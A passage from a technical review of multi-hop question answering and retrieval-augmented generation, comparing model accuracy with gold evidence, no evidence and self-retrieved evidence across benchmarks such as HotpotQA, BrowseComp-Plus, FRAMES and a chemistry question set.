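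With gold paragraphs, the plan and the sub-answers together add 1.3 points, little more than the variation between training runs. Filling in the sub-answers raises the score from 65.2% to 72.0%, which suggests that they matter more than the plan, but this comparison overstates their value. In both of these runs the model reads the last step instead of the question, and a step such as "Is #2 the same as #1?" means very little until the sub-answers replace #1 and #2. The sub-answers also came from a model reading the gold paragraphs, so no row measures what gold sub-answers would add.

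### Human-written plans for trained models

In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) tested human-written plans on five models: BART, T5, UnifiedQA-v2, LLaMA 7B and Alpaca 7B. The questions came from HotpotQA and DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. The models had the passages in every run, so the plan was the only extra information.

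Wei and colleagues supplied the plan in several ways. In some runs the model answered the sub-questions one at a time and inserted each answer into the next sub-question. In others they put labels for the required operations, such as "select" and "intersection", before the original question.

With the full training data, no method beat training on the plain question by a statistically significant margin. On HotpotQA, Alpaca scored 59.9% exact match without a plan and between 53.8% and 58.7% with one. LLaMA scored 59.8% without a plan and between 50.9% and 60.9% with one.

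Plans did help when training examples were scarce. A version of UnifiedQA-v2 that followed the sub-questions with no training on HotpotQA beat one trained on plain questions until that one was trained on between 100 and 250 examples. For T5, this took between 250 and 1,000 examples.

Following a plan also creates new ways to fail, because a wrong sub-answer can spread to later steps. This happened in 40% of the 50 errors that Wei and colleagues examined. Asked whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands, the model wrongly answered yes for Deerhunter and then combined its two answers correctly. Another 42% of the errors came from problems with the reference answers, such as a missing alternative name.

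Wei and colleagues infer that trained models learn the decomposition implicitly, but the models may never have needed it. The steps are mostly explicit in HotpotQA questions, and Min and colleagues used a one-paragraph model to show how many of these questions a reader can answer while skipping a step.

### One question worked through by hand

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides 967 human-checked, four-step test questions and records every sub-question and its answer. One question requires identifying a political party in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates.

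The author is Bernard Shaw and the country is Ireland. There are (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 committees, so the party dates from 1933 and is Fine Gael.

| Supplied | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Work out the steps and carry out all of them |
| The four sub-questions | Recall the author and the country, count the committees, find the year and recall the party |
| The sub-questions and "Bernard Shaw" | Recall the country, count the committees, find the year and recall the party |
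| The sub-questions, "Bernard Shaw", "Ireland" and "35" | Subtract 35 from 1968 and recall which Irish party dates from that year |

Some of the labels help the model more than others. The question already describes its steps, so the sub-questions save only some parsing, whereas for the Aristotle question they would supply the main idea. Supplying "Bernard Shaw" saves the model from recalling one fact, and perhaps not even that in the multiple-choice version, where the options include Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin and so point to Ireland anyway. Even when given every answer but the last, the model must still get a calculation and a fact right.

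Gu and colleagues measured the effect of correct earlier answers by running the sub-questions twice, once with gold answers to the previous steps and once with the model's own. When models answered without writing out any reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time with their own earlier answers. With gold answers, the error rate fell 4.7 points to about 28%, so most fourth-step errors don't come from earlier mistakes.

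They also report accuracy for the whole question and for the fourth sub-question, which has the same answer and the same four options. These are averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| | Answering directly | Writing out reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Fourth sub-question, after the other three | 66.9% | 79.4% |

The 66.9% implies an error rate of 33.1%, so these figures probably come from the run on the models' own earlier answers. If so, the gold sub-questions add 17 points to direct answering, and gold answers to the earlier steps add about 5 more. But a model that gets neither and writes out its reasoning gains 22 points, roughly as much as from both together. Much of the gain from a supplied plan may therefore come from working in stages, which a model can do without one. The plan still adds 7 points for models that write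 out their reasoning.

### The compositionality gap

Omanic also shows that models can fail on questions whose parts they can answer. When the models got all four sub-questions right, they answered only about 60% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning.

Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples on which a model can get from x to f(x), and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not from x to g(f(x)) in one go. Counting only the questions whose parts the model gets right turns this into a conditional error rate:

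compositionality gap = P(whole question wrong | every sub-question right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. Each model answered at least 19 of the first steps and all 20 second steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model might give the intermediate answer, "Denmark".

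The sub-questions here are used only to select which questions to count. When the model is asked the whole question, it has to produce "Denmark" again without help. A gold condition would put "Denmark" in the input. If it did so by asking for the capital of Denmark, it would repeat a sub-question the model had already answered correctly. S_gold would then be close to 100% on the selected questions by construction, and the compositionality gap would be the same as the oracle gap. The selection also differs between models because they know different facts, so the gaps for two models may be measured on different questions.

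A model can answer a multi-step question correctly even when it gets a sub-question wrong. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two-step questions with both gold documents. In English, the model got the first sub-question wrong and the second right for 7% of the two-step questions it answered correctly. This figure reached 33% for Chinese questions where at least one document was in another language. The model also got both sub-questions right for up to 18% of the two-step questions it answered incorrectly.

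Meng and colleagues then led the model through the gold sub-questions before asking for the final answer. On the cases where it had failed despite knowing the answers to both sub-questions, average F1 rose from 7.16 to 39.77. Because these cases were all failures, some of that rise would be expected from any second attempt with a new prompt. Replacing the model's sub-answers with gold ones made little difference on these cases and more on the full set, where the model's own sub-answers were often wrong. But the second gold sub-answer is normally the answer to the whole question, so that run gives the model almost everything it needs.

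### Separating the plan from the answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this leak in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, which tests models on mathematics problems. A stronger model wrote a roadmap of intermediate goals for each problem, and Wang and colleagues withheld the final step that combines them. They tested models with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus gold answers to its goals. They also included controls that multi-hop studies usually lack, in which the roadmap or the answers were wrong.

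The table shows how many problems an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved with eight attempts at each. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, except on MATH500, where Wang and colleagues required three successes. The model in the first column had extra training on intermediate goals.

| Help | NuminaMath (354 problems) | MATH500 (35) | AIME (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 3 | 2 |
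| General advice to split the problem up | 96 | 2 | 5 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 15 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap with wrong answers | 119 | 13 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap with gold answers | 140 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the gain comes from the plan. With it, the model solves 27 more problems on NuminaMath, and adding the gold answers brings another 17. On the two smaller sets, the gold answers bring no further gain. Wrong answers do surprisingly little harm, presumably because the model can work out the intermediate results itself once the plan specifies which ones to find.

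Wang and colleagues also report that on 33–48% of the NuminaMath problems, depending on the model, the model could reach every intermediate goal separately but never solved the whole problem, even with all the help. Removing apparent grading errors lowers the range to 24–37%. The true rate at which models fail to combine steps is probably lower still, because some roadmaps omit a necessary step. When Wang and colleagues retested 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures of this kind, a different 8B model solved 16 of them at least once with the same help, and five had faulty reference answers. In one clear case of failure, that model reached both goals in all eight attempts but, when given both answers, still failed all eight attempts at the whole problem.

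### Finding a path and following one

A question's wording can supply a plan even when the researcher doesn't. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" with "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?". The answer to both is Graham Cornes, but the model has to find the links itself when given the shorter question, because only the longer one lists them.

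Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions of the shorter kind and a modified copy of Wikipedia. The copy hides each name on the path everywhere except on the page of the person or thing before it. A model must go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband, Graham Cornes, unless it finds another valid route or fills in a link from memory.

Song and colleagues kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed it with no evidence, answered it with the full chain of evidence sentences, and failed again when any one sentence was missing. This selection sets the model's S_none to 0% and its S_gold to 100% on these questions. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B that had to search for the evidence itself scored 21.5%, a recovered fraction of about a fifth. Selecting questions on the outcome of a few runs makes S_none look too low and S_gold too high, but the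 gap between the search score and S_gold is large.

To locate the failures, Song and colleagues check whether a model had sufficient knowledge, meaning that it visited the page for every link or could supply the missing links when asked directly. If it had sufficient knowledge and still answered wrongly, they ask again with only the relevant evidence that it had visited. A second failure counts as "forget". A success counts as "lead-astray", because the clutter of the search had apparently prevented a correct answer. Four of the 25 models, all from 2025, show the range:

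| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Correct answers | Forget | Lead-astray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 17.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 72.5% | 21.5% | 63.4% | 19.3% |

The last two columns should add up to 100% for each model under Song and colleagues' formula, but they don't. The numbers fit better as shares of all the questions for which the model had sufficient knowledge. On that reading, GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 158 questions, and on 52 of them it failed after its own search but succeeded with the clean evidence. Supplying the clean evidence is close to a gold substitution that uses only text the system had already found.

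Song and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is combining evidence, more than finding it. Their check for whether a model has sufficient knowledge may overstate this weakness. To see whether a model knows a missing link, they ask it to complete a prompt such as "Kane Cornes has brother". The prompt names the relation to look up, which is the hint that the benchmark was built to remove. A model that knows Chad is Kane's brother but never looks for a brother has failed to find the path, yet it is counted as having the knowledge and failing to use it.

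WebDetective concludes that current systems follow given paths well but fail to discover them. It doesn't test this directly, because it has no run that restores the hints. Asking the same models the longer version of each question, with the hints included, in the same modified Wikipedia would measure how much being given the path helps them.

### When the gold passage lacks the fact

A system may also fail to retrieve the evidence needed for a step. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) tested a system based on GPT-4.1-mini on 2,417 MuSiQue questions. The system wrote its own sub-questions and retrieved three passages for each. For each of the 6,404 annotated steps, a language model judged whether the passages retrieved so far contained the answer to the gold sub-question. The judge found the answer for 68.5% of first steps but only 18.5%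 of fourth steps.

Mo and colleagues divide the steps into three groups. The fact was present in 42.0% of them. In 30.7%, the search missed the gold passage, which they call a retrieval failure. In the remaining 27.3%, the search found the gold passage but the judge found no answer in it, which they call an extraction failure. The term "extraction failure" is misleading, since the judge assessed the text and not how well GPT-4.1-mini read it. One example in the judge's instructions is a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* but doesn't say where he was born.

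As this division predicts, further retrieval helped mainly with retrieval failures. Fetching 20 passages and keeping the best three raised accuracy on those failures by 25.3 points. On extraction failures, further retrieval made almost no difference (−0.5 points).

The number of extraction failures depends heavily on the counting method. Mo and colleagues also report a stricter count, which requires the search to have found the gold passage for that particular step. Under this count there are 598 extraction failures, which make up about 9% of all steps instead of 27%, and 18% of the steps without an answer instead of 47%. Some of these failures may also be the judge's mistakes, since most of its disagreements with human annotators came from missing an answer they could see.

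Even by the stricter count, when the system had the gold passage for a step, the judge found no answer to the sub-question 18% of the time. A model that fails when given gold paragraphs may therefore have lacked a fact that the benchmark's annotators believed they had supplied.

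## FRAMES and BrowseComp-Plus: gold documents for search questions

The oracle gap can be very large on questions that take many searches to answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 scores 15% when it searches by keyword and 93% when it receives the labelled documents. This gap reflects more than retrieval, because much of the reasoning in these questions is deciding what to search for, and the gold documents supply the result of that reasoning along with the text. In FRAMES, a slightly older benchmark, more of the reasoning comes after the search, and the gap is much smaller.

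### FRAMES: work that remains after the search

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the year, in Roman numerals, five years after the founding of North America's largest country. A model has to identify Canada, find the date 1867, add five and convert 1872 to MDCCCLXXII. A gold article on Canada would identify the country and contain the date, but the model would still have to find the date in the article, add five and convert the result.

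The table gives accuracy for two Gemini models from 2024. BM25 is a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| What the model receives | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.408 | 0.263 |
| Two articles from one BM25 search | 0.452 | 0.288 |
| Four articles from one BM25 search | 0.474 | 0.315 |
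| Articles from five rounds of its own BM25 searches | 0.66 | – |
| All gold articles | 0.729 | 0.665 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro with five rounds of searching, the recovered fraction is

(0.66 − 0.408) / (0.729 − 0.408) = 0.252 / 0.321 = 79%

A single search that uses the question itself as the query recovers only 21%, even with four articles. The longer version used the same search method, but the model wrote five queries per round, each returning up to ten articles, and could base later queries on what it had already read. It could therefore collect up to 250 articles, so some of the improvement may come from the larger number of articles.

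The 79% is probably too high, because the instructions also changed. In the five-round runs, Krishna and colleagues gave the model examples of good query sequences and told it to think step by step. The gold run was a single call with the question and the articles. On questions that need calculation, the searching model scored higher than the gold run, which suggests that the extra instructions or steps helped with more than finding articles. If the same help had raised the gold score to, say, 0.80, the recovered fraction would be 64%.

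Given all the gold articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro still got 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of these errors were on questions that annotators had labelled as needing calculation, table reading, or a final step such as converting to Roman numerals. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model had the facts but failed to reason over them. That is plausible, but the labels describe the questions rather than the mistakes, so copying the wrong date into a correct subtraction would be counted the same way as subtracting wrongly.

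### A fixed corpus for BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. It doesn't record which web pages support the answers. Systems search the live web, so a score can change when a page or search engine changes. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so researchers can vary the retriever or the model and keep everything else the same.

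To find the supporting documents, BrowseComp-Plus gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to search the web. For every clue in the question, o3 had to list a page and the passage that confirmed it. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the results. They marked the text that justified each clue and judged whether the documents would let a person answer the whole question. If the documents weren't enough, the students searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

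| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
| o3 returned usable evidence | 1,142 |
| Every cited page downloaded successfully | 1,005 |
| Students accepted the evidence | 830 |

The remaining questions have an average of 6.1 labelled documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer. Chen and colleagues call only the documents containing the answer "gold", but their gold condition supplies all the labelled documents. To make searching difficult, they also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and added the resulting web pages as distractors, about 76 per question.

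### Recomputing the gap

Chen and colleagues tested two models with the labelled documents. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the retriever in the middle columns, compares texts by meaning instead of by shared words.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | The same, with a tool for reading whole documents | All labelled documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 43.61% | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 11.69% | 83.25% |

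GPT-4.1's oracle gap is 79 points with BM25, 58 with the better retriever, and 50 once the model can also read whole documents. The standard search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer does not appear that early in any of the documents that contain it. Part of the original gap therefore came from the model seeing too little of the documents the retriever had found.

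Newer systems have closed most of the gap. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, reached 83.1% with GPT-5.5 and BM25, the same keyword method with which GPT-4.1 scored 15%. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, reached 94.94% with GPT-5.4, to their knowledge the best result so far. CORE is a harness, the software that runs a model's searches and controls how much of each result the model sees. It returns the most relevant snippet from each passage, and the model can request the surrounding text.

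The best full-system score is now 1.45 points above GPT-4.1's score with gold documents, but this difference isn't an oracle gap because the two scores come from different models and were graded by different language models. When Hsu and colleagues regraded the GPT-5 runs that Chen and colleagues had released, the scores rose by 2 to 3 points, which is more than the 1.45-point difference. Vuong and colleagues report no run of GPT-5.4 with gold documents, but its oracle gap with CORE can be at most about 5 points because no score can exceed 100%.

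The same reasoning gives a minimum recovered fraction for Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a smaller model trained for this kind of search. It scored 4.58% without tools and 80.12% with CORE. Gold documents could raise its score to at most 100%, so its recovered fraction is at least 75.54/95.42, or 79%.

That model could answer almost none of the questions from memory, but others can answer many. *BrowseComp-Plus* has no empty condition, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports one for six more recent models, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The models averaged 26.1% without tools, and MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5%. When they could search a version of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus without its labelled documents, the average fell to 6.2%. Scores can thus be far lower with a fruitless search than with no search, and using the lower score as the empty condition would make the documents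 look more valuable.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, ran all three conditions on 80 of the questions, but gave the model the labelled documents only for the questions it had missed with search. They moved the questions to a collection of 553 million documents assembled for other purposes, and edited 43 of the questions to do so. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% from memory and 85.0% with search, and it answered all 12 of the missed questions correctly when given the labelled documents. If it would also answer the other 68 correctly with their labelled documents, S_gold is 100% and the recovered fraction is 32.5/47.5, or 68%.

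### Which stage contains the reasoning?

Chen and colleagues take GPT-4.1's score of 93.49% as evidence that the corpus is sound, since a model without special training in reasoning can answer nearly every question from the labelled documents. They also take it to show that the retriever is important, because a perfect one would let the model reach that score.

One of their questions shows why the second conclusion is too simple. The answer is a country's date of independence, and finding it requires, among other things, identifying a former head of state who shares a first name with a Disney character. The person is Moana Carcasses, a former prime minister of Vanuatu. A model might find him by listing Disney characters, checking their names against lists of politicians and dropping the candidates that fail the other clues. Once it has Vanuatu, finding the date is trivial. Nothing in the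 question's wording would lead a retriever to a page about Vanuatu, so a retriever that returned one would have to solve most of the question itself.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that the clue is also slightly wrong, because Vanuatu's prime minister is its head of government, not its head of state. The mistake could send a searching model to the wrong lists, but it is unlikely to mislead a model that already has documents about Carcasses and Vanuatu. Such flaws lower S_pred more than S_gold, which widens the gap.

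In HotpotQA's distractor setting, the first stage chooses from ten paragraphs that the model already has. In BrowseComp-Plus, the intermediate output comes from a loop. The model writes a query, the retriever returns documents, and the model uses them to write the next query. Replacing everything the loop collected with gold documents removes the retriever's failures and the model's bad queries in one go, so the oracle gap can't separate the two. Changing one part of the loop at a time gives a better idea:

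| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever: BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | GPT-4.1 | 14.58% to 35.42% |
| Retriever: BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | GPT-5 | 55.90% to 70.12% |
| BM25 settings: default to tuned for long documents | GPT-5.4, on 100 questions | 64.0% to 82.0% |
| Model: GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.42% to 70.12% |
| Reasoning effort: low to high | gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 13.37% to 34.58% |

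The first three rows support Chen and colleagues. A better retriever, or better settings for an old one, adds 14 to 21 points with the same model, but a better model adds 35 points with the same retriever. Better queries may not account for all 35 points, since GPT-5 may also answer more questions correctly without retrieved documents and do better with incomplete evidence.

The last row is the most informative, because both the model and the retriever stay fixed. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B made about 24 searches per question instead of 2, and the share of labelled documents it found rose from 17% to 49%. The lower share resulted from the model stopping its search too early, but a researcher who looked only at that figure could blame the retriever. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to difficulty in combining reasoning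 with search, since it does much better when given the documents.

Models also fail when the retriever has returned the documents they need. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the retriever with ordinary text-search commands that let the model look for exact words and read the lines around them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 69.0% to 80.0%. It solved 176 questions that it had missed with the retriever, and missed 76 that it had got right. The retriever had returned every document containing the answer for 59 of the 176 questions, some of them for 83, and none for the other 34.

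Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.5. Its searches returned 94.7% of the labelled documents somewhere in ranked lists of up to 1,000 results, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. It answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, so it didn't need every document. Still, even if the lists had included every labelled document, little would have changed unless the model also looked further down them.

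*LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of the models' queries on BrowseComp-Plus started from something that first appeared in their own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. It treats this as a weakness because the models are using search to confirm what they already believe. But proposing a name and checking it is a sensible way to answer a question like the one about Vanuatu, and the count doesn't separate good guesses from remembered answers.

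A more direct test would give the model the right queries and leave it to retrieve and read the documents. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test on StrategyQA, where gold plans improved retrieval but not accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, such a run would show how much of the 79 points comes from knowing what to look for and how much from finding it.

### Evidence collected with the answer known

The way Chen and colleagues collected the documents may have made the gold condition easier. Because o3 had the answer, it could look up the right person or place and check each clue. A model without the answer has to consider and reject other candidates, and the labelled set mostly lacks pages about them. If several documents are about the same person, a model can guess that the question is about that person without checking every clue. HotpotQA's gold sentences allow a similar shortcut.

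Chen and colleagues don't test how often this happens. They could do so by adding an equal amount of material on a plausible wrong candidate. *CMASS* does this to a small extent, because 11% of its labelled documents for the BrowseComp-Plus questions serve only to rule out other answers. With the labelled documents, GPT-6.1 Sol still got all 12 of the questions it had missed right, which suggests that a strong model doesn't need every document to support the right answer. But 12 questions is a small sample, and the remaining documents still favour the right answer.

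The selection of questions also raises the gold score. The students kept a question only if they judged that a person could answer it from the documents, so a competent reader was likely to score high. GPT-4.1 answered 776 of the 830 questions correctly (93.49%). If it had failed all 436 of the discarded questions, it would have scored 61% on the original 1,266. That is only a lower bound, since some of the 436 were dropped for reasons such as a page that wouldn't download, and others may have been faulty. The selection may also have raised the search scores, because it favours questions whose evidence a search engine can reach. Its effect on the gap is therefore uncertain.

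None of this undermines the first of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. They wanted a corpus that contains the evidence for every question, and discarding questions without evidence is the right way to build one. The gold run is a fairly good check on the students' judgement. Annotators reviewed the 54 or so questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong and found that the documents supported the answers. An empty run with GPT-4.1 would have strengthened the check by showing how many questions the model could answer without documents, though its 14.58% accuracy with BM25 suggests that it could answer few.

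The score with search depends on the size of the corpus, but the gold score doesn't, because adding distractors makes the right documents harder to find without changing the labelled set. When Li and colleagues doubled the corpus to 200,000 documents, the accuracy of their text-search system fell by 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and at 400,000 documents it fell to 37.5%. GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 94.94% on the original corpus, but 68.42% on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions moved to the collection of 553 million documents. Those 57 questions may differ in difficulty from the full set, so the size of the collection may not explain the whole drop.

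## Chemistry questions where a model's own retrieval beats gold evidence

GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES both scored higher with gold documents than with their own searches. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on chemistry questions. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model reads retrieved text before it answers.) All eleven language models they tested did better with evidence they found themselves than with the gold paragraphs. For the three models they examined further, having the models write out their reasoning over the gold paragraphs removed about four fifths of the difference.

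### Questions built from a graph of chemical facts

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used language models to extract substances, processes and the relations between them from the introductions of chemistry preprints, joined these into a graph, and added descriptions from Wikipedia and the chemical database PubChem. To make each question, a program picked a path of one to four relations, called hops, each from a different text, and OpenAI's o3-mini turned the path into a single question. The gold intermediate is the set of paragraphs that the path's relations came from.

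One question asks for a process that makes carboxylic acids safely by using a certain substance in place of a gas. The substance is the simplest carboxylic acid, can be produced from carbon dioxide, and has antibacterial and preservative properties. The answer is carbonylation, in which this substance, formic acid, can replace toxic carbon monoxide.

The two gold paragraphs link carbon dioxide to formic acid and formic acid to carbonylation. They don't mention two details the question refers to, that formic acid is the simplest carboxylic acid and that it kills bacteria. Those details probably came from Wikipedia or PubChem. A model can answer this question without them because carbonylation is the only process the paragraphs describe as making carboxylic acids.

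### The three conditions

Astaraki and colleagues ran the empty, gold and predicted conditions on 1,186 of these questions. In the gold condition, the model receives all the gold paragraphs at once and cannot search. The paragraphs average 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question comes with only about 750 tokens of evidence.

In the predicted condition, the model works in a loop:

1. The system searches the corpus with the original question and returns the ten best passages, each up to 220 words long.
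2. The model writes a partial answer that records what it has established so far.
3. It either writes a new query for a missing fact or decides to stop.
4. If it searches again, it sees ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier search, and its own earlier queries and partial answers. It then returns to step 2.
5. When it stops, or after five searches, it writes a final answer from the passages.

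Another language model, GPT-5-mini, grades the answers and accepts synonyms and chemical formulas. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the oracle gap in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Gold paragraphs | Loop | Oracle gap | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.29 | 56.32 | 81.96 | −25.64 | 207% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.13 | 53.54 | 70.40 | −16.86 | 159% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.52 | 68.13 | 84.49 | −16.36 | 153% |
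| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.02 | 73.85 | 87.68 | −13.83 | 141% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.80 | 73.27 | 86.09 | −12.82 | 138% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.27 | 73.85 | 84.40 | −10.55 | 132% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.04 | 72.51 | 82.29 | −9.78 | 129% |
| GPT-5 | 45.11 | 71.68 | 80.86 | −9.18 | 135% |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.49 | 72.51 | 78.67 | −6.16 | 117% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.85 | 72.26 | 77.66 | −5.40 | 117% |
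| Mistral Large | 32.29 | 72.60 | 75.30 | −2.70 | 107% |
| **Mean** | **37.16** | **69.14** | **80.89** | **−11.75** | **137%** |

For the mean scores, the recovered fraction is

(80.89 − 37.16) / (69.14 − 37.16) = 43.73 / 31.98 = 1.37

The fraction was also above 1 on Cengiz's Polish law questions, but the denominator there was only five questions. The denominator here is 32 points, averaged over eleven models, so chance is a poor explanation. The loop must give the models something that the gold condition doesn't.

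### Ten tokens against 449

The most obvious difference is how much the models write. GPT-4o produced an average of 10 tokens in the gold condition, enough for little more than the answer, and 449 in the loop, where it also had to write queries and partial answers. A language model can use what it has already written to work out an answer, so the two runs differ in computation as well as in evidence.

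To test how much this matters, Astaraki and colleagues gave three of the models the gold paragraphs again, with new instructions to split the question into sub-questions, answer each one from the text and check the result before giving a final answer.

| Model | Gold, original prompt | Gold, step by step | Loop | Share of the difference removed | Output tokens, step by step | Output tokens, loop |
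|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.32% | 78.08% | 81.96% | 85% | 262 | 449 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.13% | 81.45% | 84.49% | 81% | 910 | 715 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 73.27% | 83.22% | 86.09% | 78% | 2,134 | 4,309 |

GPT-4o gained 21.76 of the 25.64 points between its gold score and its loop score. Written reasoning therefore accounts for about 85% of its negative gap, although the instructions also specified how to divide the work. On Omanic, models that wrote out their reasoning gained a similar 22 points without any gold text.

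With the new gold score, GPT-4o's recovered fraction falls from 207% to 108%. This figure still mixes step-by-step reasoning with short answers, because GPT-4o used only about 9 tokens in the empty condition. A fair ratio would need step-by-step reasoning in the empty condition as well.

Seven of the eleven models already reason before they answer, even when they have the gold paragraphs. Their gaps average 9.67 points, against 15.39 for the other four. But they wrote roughly six to eight times as much in the loop as in the gold condition. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points from the step-by-step instructions even though it was already writing 715 tokens per question. The gaps for the other reasoning models might shrink in the same way, but none of them was tested with those instructions.

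Short answers don't hurt every model equally. Mistral Large wrote only 14 tokens per question with the gold paragraphs and still scored 72.60%, about as high as the reasoning models. Without context, it scored the same as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's unusually large gap partly reflects its poor performance when it had to answer immediately.

### What explains the last three or four points?

Astaraki and colleagues reply that extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Their best evidence is that the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more with the gold paragraphs than in the loop (910 tokens against 715) but scored 3 points lower with them. They attribute the loop's remaining advantage to staging, meaning that the model gathers evidence gradually and bases each search on its reasoning so far.

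The comparison rules out output length as the only cause, at least for this model, but it doesn't equalise computation because it leaves out input length. In the gold condition, Claude reads a few hundred tokens of evidence once. In the loop, it reads up to 2,200 words after the first search, and nearly 4,000 if it reaches the fifth. The loop therefore gives the model several times more text than the gold condition does, which undermines one proposed explanation for why staging helps, that it keeps the model's attention on a small amount of text.

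The extra passages may also contain useful facts that the gold paragraphs lack, like the description of formic acid. Such omissions could lower accuracy in the step-by-step run, whose instructions banned outside knowledge. The loop's instructions also required answers to come strictly from the passages, but models sometimes used memory anyway. In one published example, the loop never found the passage for the middle hop, but the model still gave the right answer, apparently from its own knowledge.

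When a model stopped the loop after its first search, it had read only the ten passages retrieved with the original question. Among questions it had missed with the gold paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 79% right when it stopped at this point, and GPT-5 about 64%. Staging can't explain these successes, because there was only one stage. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a single search, since the models chose when to stop and would have stopped after one search more often on easier questions. Any second attempt would also have corrected some answers.

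On eight one-hop questions, all eleven models failed in the gold condition, but at least one answered correctly in the loop. A one-hop question has no chain of evidence to assemble, and most of the models had already reasoned over its gold paragraph. The correct answers in the loop therefore seem more likely to come from extra text, or from another eleven attempts, than from staging.

Two further runs would help separate the causes. One would test the extra text without staging by putting all the passages from the loop into a single prompt with the step-by-step instructions. The other would test staging by feeding only the gold paragraphs through the loop, one at a time.

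But extra text can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested four models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The models scored 58–64% with twenty passages from one search, 67–74% with the passages people had marked as gold, and only 60–67% with both. If extra text helped in the chemistry study, it was probably because the gold paragraphs were less complete or because the models could search again for what was missing.

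The same study did find evidence that beat the human gold passages. For each model, the researchers selected the passages that individually turned a wrong answer into a right one, and scores rose to 79–82%. They needed the answer key to select these passages, so the result doesn't show that a retriever could find them. Models also scored lower with passages chosen for another model than with the human gold passages.

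### The choice of questions may lower the gold score

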